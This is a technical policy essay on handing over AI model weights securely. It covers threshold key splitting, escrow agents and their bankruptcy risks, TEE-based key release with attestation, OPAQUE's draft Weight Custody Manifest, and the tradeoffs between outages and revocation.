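*When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's explanation. The three committee members were independent trustees who each held part of the key material, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. The association wanted to ensure that no two trustees could learn the result or read individual votes by themselves. One trustee then lost his private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so nobody could decrypt the tally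 or work out who had won.

The association held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates. It lowered the threshold to two of three and promised clearer written procedures, according to *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as a trustee.

Benaloh and colleagues had identified this weakness in the Helios set-up, which they called even more fragile than a single key because losing any one of the keys stops the count. They also described a simple remedy for three trustees sitting around a table, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys, without needing Shamir's mathematics.

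The lower threshold lets two trustees collude, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader suggested requiring three of five keys. Collusion would then require three trustees, and the system would still tolerate two lost keys. If each key had independent 5% risks of loss and theft, the overall chances of loss and theft would fall to about 0.12% each, but the association would have to find two more reliable trustees.

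The association could ask its members to vote again, but a receiver that loses the key to the only remaining copy of a model cannot recover the model. The holders should therefore prove that they have working shares before the sender deletes anything. Whoever splits the key can prepare a few random questions about each share beforehand, like the storage challenges for the weights, and use them later to check that the holders still have their shares.

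### What splitting can't protect

In a Helios election, each trustee uses their own part of the key to do some of the decryption, so nobody has to put the whole key together. The combined result is a tally that everybody may see. The same technique would help less with weights, because decrypting them produces the model itself. Once the receiver's machines have the readable weights, a thief who breaks into those machines doesn't need any part of the key.

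Somebody may also have known the whole key from the start, as the dealer does in Shamir's scheme, and could have kept a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever sees all of it. But Benaloh and colleagues warn that this takes several rounds of secret messages and much more complicated code. They found that one published version, which supposedly worked for any threshold, was insecure if most of the participants were dishonest.

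In a handover, generating the key jointly would achieve little before delivery, because the sender already has the unencrypted weights. It would be more useful for the receiver's long-term backups, where no single employee should be able to recover the key.

### Depositing weights with an escrow agent

Escrow for software is well established. The developer deposits its source code with a neutral agent to protect customers who depend on the program in case the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. Baldia's guide for lawyers, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, describes how these contracts work. The law firm Baker Donelson writes in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that escrow of model weights is becoming more common as AI companies fail, but it gives no examples. There seems to be no public case of an agent releasing the weights of a leading model.

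Baldia advises depositing everything a reasonably technical person would need to run, maintain and modify the software independently. For a model, that would include the weights and the accompanying files and programs. The developer should also update the deposit with each new version, or the customer could receive a model that its own products stopped using two years ago.

Somebody also has to test the deposit. Baldia lists points for the contract to settle, including who attends the test, who pays and how long the developer has to fix any faults. An agent can easily check hashes, but that wouldn't reveal a missing program or a wrong key. A proper test means decrypting the model and running it on suitable chips, which temporarily creates another usable copy. The parties could do this together on an isolated machine, then erase the machine and encrypt the deposit again with a new key.

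In a handover, the receiver can hold the encrypted files while the escrow agent holds the key, or only one share of it, so the agent doesn't need to store the model.

### Release conditions and disputes

Typical grounds for release are that the developer has gone bankrupt, has seriously broken the contract or has abandoned the product. Some contracts add the dismissal of key staff or a change of owner. Baldia describes the usual procedure:

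1. The customer tells the agent in writing that one of the conditions applies.
2. The agent informs the developer, usually within five business days.
3. The developer usually has 30 days to object or put things right.
4. If the developer stays silent, the agent releases the deposit. If it objects, the agent keeps the deposit while the parties settle their dispute.

Even an undisputed release can therefore take more than five weeks. If the developer has already switched off its service, the customer has no working model in the meantime. Baldia suggests negotiating shorter deadlines for essential software and immediate access in some cases, such as bankruptcy.

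A dispute can last much longer, because the agent usually waits for joint instructions or an order from a court or arbitrator. Two organisations that don't trust each other need a third party for a fair exchange, but it helps if that party has little to judge. A condition such as "release the key when the receiver signs for files with this hash" is easier to apply than "release it after a material breach". The parties to a handover can probably reduce most conditions to signed documents and dates.

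The parties also have to decide what happens if one side doesn't respond. Releasing the deposit after 30 days of silence protects a customer whose supplier has disappeared. For a dangerous model, it would also let anyone trigger a release by intercepting the agent's letter or keeping the developer's staff offline for a month. It seems better for the agent to wait until two named people confirm the release of such a model, even though it might then stay locked for a long time.

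### When a party goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy is the main reason for software escrow, but it can also hinder a release. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most attempts to take the company's property. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, notes that the halt covers property "wherever located and by whomever held". An escrow agent may therefore hesitate to hand over a bankrupt developer's weights without a court's permission.

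Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code gives some protection to a customer with a licence. If a bankrupt developer abandons the contract, the customer can keep using the licensed intellectual property as long as it goes on paying royalties. The developer also may not interfere with a contractual right to obtain the material from somebody else, such as an escrow agent.

Baker Donelson thinks this right probably covers weights that qualify as trade secrets. But they qualify only if the developer took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and failing companies often cut their security budgets. Poor security could therefore make the weights easier to steal and weaken the customer's right to them.

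The developer may not own everything in the deposit either. Many AI companies adapt somebody else's model under a licence they can't pass on. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), American appeals courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a licence. The courts that cover California and Delaware, where many AI companies are based or registered, follow the stricter rule. A customer could therefore receive complete files and a working key but have no permission to run the model.

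Both firms call this area of law largely uncharted. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company in June 2025 did little to clarify it, because the case was mostly about alleged fraud. Anyone moving weights out of a struggling company would do better to finish the transfer, including the change of ownership, before the company files for bankruptcy.

The escrow agent can fail as well. Baldia recommends a right to end the contract if the agent goes bankrupt, but American bankruptcy law often blocks such clauses. Agents can usually also withdraw with about 60 days' notice. The deposit then goes back to the developer, which doesn't help if the developer no longer exists. Having another holder from the start is safer.

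### Is an escrow agent just another target?

An escrow agent is one more organisation that could be robbed or fail. If each organisation has the same 5% risks of theft and loss as before, giving the agent a second full copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 5% to 0.25% but raises the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75%. If the receiver instead holds the encrypted files and the agent holds the only key, the chance of theft falls to 0.25% and the chance of loss rises to 9.75%, because a thief has to rob both organisations but a failure at either one makes the model unrecoverable.

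Splitting the key reduces both risks if the escrow agent has only one of three shares, any two shares are enough to recover the key, and at least two sites store the encrypted files. A thief who robs the agent can't read the weights, and the other two holders can recover the key if the agent disappears. Splitting the key also prevents the agent from blocking access on its own. Shamir warned that requiring everyone's consent lets any one member paralyse the group, and an agent with the only key could do the same by refusing to act or raising its fees.

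The holders also have to be independent of each other, with different software and different owners. If two of them are in the same country, one court order might force both to hand over their shares. When a model is being moved, the sender shouldn't keep a share once the receiver has accepted the model. If it did, it would need only one cooperative holder to recover the key, and it might still have a forgotten backup of the encrypted files.

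A split key suits a model that nobody is running, such as an old version in long-term storage or a delivery still waiting for its key. A model in daily use needs a working key or readable weights on the receiver's machines, because contacting two organisations every time a server restarts would be impractical. The split key then serves as a backup that greatly reduces the risk of loss, but it does little against a thief inside the receiver's network. Preventing that theft requires other defences, such as hardware checks before a machine gets the key.

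## Can the sender hand over weights and still control their use?

The sender can keep some control by delivering the weights encrypted and having a key server release the key only to approved machines running approved software, for a limited time. This lets the sender influence where the model runs and for how long, but gives it little control over what people ask the model. The receiver may still extract the weights by attacking its own hardware. Even an honest receiver can lose access to the model whenever something interrupts the supply of keys.

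### What the two sides want

Developers mostly protect closed weights by keeping them on their own servers and selling access. NVIDIA points out that many business customers would rather process their data on machines they control.

After an ordinary delivery, a developer can no longer ban a user or withdraw the model. Developers therefore want revocation, a technical way to end the receiver's use of the model.

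Governments and companies that depend on a model often want one that no outsider can shut down. The Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* describes sovereignty for governments as keeping control of critical technology. Companies also want to avoid updates by the provider that can force them to retest their products.

These customers fear a shutdown like the one in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Both were offline worldwide for eighteen days, according to the newsletter siliconsandstudio. A foreign ministry that depended on either model could have done nothing to restore access.

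### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

The method relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware encrypts the area's memory and blocks outside software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the TEE is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation, σ, roughly like this:

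σ = Sign(*sk*; Hash(*code*), *nonce*)

- *sk* is a secret signing key that the hardware protects.
- Hash(*code*) is the measurement, a hash of the software in the TEE.
- *nonce* is a random number that the checker picks for this one request.

The checker verifies σ with the matching public key. The random number keeps the receiver from reusing an old answer, as the fresh key does in a storage challenge.

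A handover using this method might go as follows. The sequence is an illustration that combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with a draft standard from the company OPAQUE:

1. Prepare: the sender encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software that will run them, and writes a policy listing the measurements it accepts.
2. Measure: the receiver starts that software in a TEE on its own machine, and the hardware computes the measurement.
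3. Sign: the key server sends a random number. The hardware signs it together with the measurement and a temporary public key that the TEE has just created.
4. Check: the key server verifies the signature, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it, and compares the measurement with the policy.
5. Release: the key server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
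6. Decrypt: the TEE opens the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.
7. Renew or revoke: the TEE has to renew its permission regularly. If it can't, it stops the model and wipes the key.

The temporary public key prevents a relay attack. Without it, the receiver could forward an attestation from an approved machine and collect a readable key on an unapproved one.

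The TEE has to decrypt the weights because computing directly on encrypted numbers is still far too slow. Duddu and He say such methods take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 28 hours.

The sender's control also depends on who runs the key manager. In NVIDIA's design, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key manager on the customer's premises. That suits a closed network, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the receiver's staff administer the key manager, the sender has to trust them.

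### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (running programs inside TEEs), released its draft standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer".

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and contains the release policy. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that both the model's builder and the organisation that runs the key server sign the policy. The key server must also be set up in advance to accept a specific manifest. Otherwise, a receiver could write a more permissive policy, sign it with its own keys and present it as genuine.

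Siddique tried the public example with two requests. The program released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one because that measurement wasn't on the accepted list. This shows that the program applies the policy correctly, but it doesn't show that the hardware keeps a secret, because the example uses invented attestations and a placeholder key and involves neither model weights nor a TEE.

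The published tests have the same limit. The software passed all 91 tests, but they use made-up certificates and don't check the cryptographic evidence from an accelerator. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

Siddique acknowledges that the standard leaves some problems for others to solve. The specification has not reached version 1.0. A program can record that it has wiped a key while the key is still in the machine's memory. A matching measurement shows only that the machine runs the approved software, which may be unsafe. For example, if that software includes a function for exporting the weights, the receiver can use it.

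### Confidential inference

The idea is older than OPAQUE's standard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model so that the model's owner, the users and the company providing the computers don't have to trust one another with their secrets. These secrets include users' questions and the model's answers as well as the weights. One use is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer. The paper is a design guide, whereas OPAQUE proposes a file format and rules that different companies' products could share.

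Pattern Labs and Anthropic rely on several guarantees from the company providing the computers, including that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. A large cloud company has a reputation to protect and usually little use for the weights. In a handover, though, the receiver may provide the computers, so the sender would depend on guarantees from the organisation it wants to keep away from the weights.

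The guide covers only running a finished model, and warns that insecure backups could defeat the whole arrangement. It also suggests that the owner of a dangerous model might want to keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the owner never has direct access to them. This could also help with a transfer, because a sender that had never held readable weights would have much better evidence that destroying its keys left it without a usable copy.

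### Where the hardware protection stops

The protection has to cover the accelerators as well as the machine's main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the key, and the main processor just passes on encrypted data. In another, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so a flaw in either piece of hardware could expose the weights.

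NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators also depend on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft SL5 standard that Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on code both rely on a TEE on that processor. They also warn that current products can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. One possible remedy is to let the accelerator run only fixed programs that have been checked for such leaks, both individually and in combination.

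Physical attacks are the most serious gap for a handover. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude them, and NVIDIA's documentation explicitly excludes them, as well as side channels such as measurements of power use. Researchers have published successful physical attacks on confidential computing hardware.

A receiver owns the building and can work on the machine undisturbed for months, whereas an attacker at a cloud data centre first has to get past the guards. RAND's conditions for using TEEs at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, so the commercial products that Thiergart and colleagues describe are inadequate for the models that most need them. If a receiver did extract the weights, the sender could no longer revoke access to that copy.

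NVIDIA claims that a developer using its system "retains exclusive control" of the weights, which is too strong given these exclusions. According to NVIDIA's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology to protect closed weights on customers' premises. This suggests that some developers find the remaining risk acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the protection would hold against a determined customer.

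### Control over the machine, not the questions

Under NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the customer decides who may use the model, what they may enter and which records to keep. The developer has no access to the customer's data or operating logs, so it might never learn that a suspicious user it would have noticed and banned on its own servers is using the delivered model.

The sender can build a safety filter into the approved software. Removing the filter would change the software's measurement, so the key would not be released. But a filter can't investigate a pattern of requests as a security team can, and the sender may not find out if the filter fails. The filter also doesn't stop the receiver from training another model on the first model's answers.

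The receiver also takes a risk, because it can't freely inspect the developer's software while running it. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a malicious software package from the developer. NVIDIA suggests that customers with demanding security needs ask for a source code review or an outside audit. The receiver can also restrict the network connections the software may use.

### How an honest receiver can lose the model

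Any break in the chain of approvals can leave the receiver with complete files that it can't run:

| What happens | Why the model stops | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The permission or licence expires | The TEE stops the model and wipes the key | The sender |
| The key server is unreachable | The TEE can't renew, and a restarted machine can't get a key | Whoever runs the server or the network |
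| The hardware maker revokes a certificate | The key server rejects the attestation | The hardware maker, or the receiver by replacing the hardware |
| A firmware update fails or changes the measurement | The machine no longer matches the policy | The receiver by restoring the old version, or the sender by approving the new one |
| The sender goes bankrupt | Nobody renews permissions or approves new software | Possibly nobody |

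NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists several such causes, including mismatched firmware, an unavailable key manager, and missing or outdated revocation data, which can stop a machine that has nothing wrong with it. An NVIDIA operations guide adds that if somebody clears a setting called the GPU ready-state after attestation, the accelerator's software won't load until the operator resets the whole virtual machine.

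Such faults may also be harder to repair than ordinary ones. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends giving the operator information about the machine's health and attestation, but not the weights, the keys or the data being processed. The receiver's engineers may see that the key server did not release a key, but need the sender's help to find out why.

### A three-day outage

Suppose the receiver's machines each renew their permission when half of its time has run out, and the key server then fails for 72 hours. When the server fails, each machine has between half and all of its permission time left, and it will be offline for 72 hours minus that remaining time.

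| Length of permission | Model stops after | Time offline | Time the receiver can keep running after the sender decides to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | About 71 hours | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours | 48 to 60 hours | 12 to 24 hours |
| 30 days | It keeps running | None | 15 to 30 days |

The 30-day permission lets the receiver keep working through the outage, but it also delays revocation by at least 15 days. If foreign customers had held such permissions in June 2026, their machines could have kept running for most of the eighteen days, which would have pleased the customers but not the American government.

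If the key exists only in the TEE's memory, a machine that restarts during the outage loses it, however long its permission lasts. A power cut would wipe the key on every machine at once, and none could get a new one until the server came back.

A sender that grants long permissions can't rely on an emergency order to stop, because the receiver controls the network and can block the order, and the TEE can't distinguish a blocked message from a failed connection. An expiry date works without any message, provided the TEE has a clock that the receiver can't turn back. Siddique notes that companies using OPAQUE's standard need a suitable source of time.

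### Grace periods

An offline grace period lets the model run for a fixed time after a missed renewal. This helps in an outage, but it also delays revocation, because the receiver can start the grace period deliberately by disconnecting from the network. With a one-day permission and six days' grace, a receiver could keep running the model for up to seven days after the sender revokes access.

A grace period is more useful if the approved software limits what the model can be used for during that time. For instance, it could answer only a tenth of the usual requests or allow only certain tasks. A hospital could then keep its most urgent work going, while a receiver that cut the connection on purpose would gain much less. These limits wouldn't be enough for a model that could do great harm with a single answer.

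On a network with no outside connection, the parties could keep the key server inside the network and bring in each renewal as a small signed file on a drive. If a courier delivered a file once a month, the sender could revoke the model by not sending the next one. The receiver would be safe from internet outages, but would depend on the courier arriving on time.

### A second key holder

A second organisation, such as an escrow agent, could run a spare key server. If each server is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a receiver that relies on one server loses access for almost nine hours a year. With two, it would lose access for about 32 seconds a year, as long as the servers failed independently.

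This makes revocation harder, because the sender has to get both servers to refuse. The second holder could agree to issue permissions for only one day at a time, each after checking by telephone that the sender hasn't revoked the model. If nobody answered, the agreement would have to specify whether the second holder issues the permission anyway, which favours the receiver, or withholds it, which favours the sender.

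A spare server also doesn't help when the machine itself fails the check, since both servers apply the same policy. The receiver should therefore try each firmware update on one machine first, and the sender should approve the new measurement before the receiver updates the others. The old version should stay on the approved list for a while, unless it has a serious security flaw.

If the sender goes bankrupt and nobody else can approve new software, the receiver has to keep using the old version until it becomes unsafe or a certificate expires. Whoever holds the spare key therefore also needs the authority to change the policy, and enough technical knowledge to use that authority sensibly.

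Alternatively, the agreement could give the receiver the key permanently if the sender closes down. That would turn supervised use into a copy transfer when the sender could no longer object, so a sender should promise this only for a model it would be willing to hand over outright.
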